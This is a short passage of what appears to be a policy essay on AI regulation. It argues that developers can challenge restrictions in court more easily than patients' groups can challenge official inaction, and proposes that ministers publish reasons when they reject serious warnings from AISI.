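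Access to the courts is also unequal. A developer can usually challenge a restriction, but the patients' group will seldom be able to challenge a decision to do nothing in the US or the EU. In England it can bring a case but will probably lose. Officials who want to stay out of court therefore have a reason to be lenient. Parliament could reduce this imbalance by requiring the minister to publish reasons whenever he rejects a serious warning from AISI. The patients' group could then ask a judge to decide whether the minister had given reasons and whether those reasons addressed the testers' findings.
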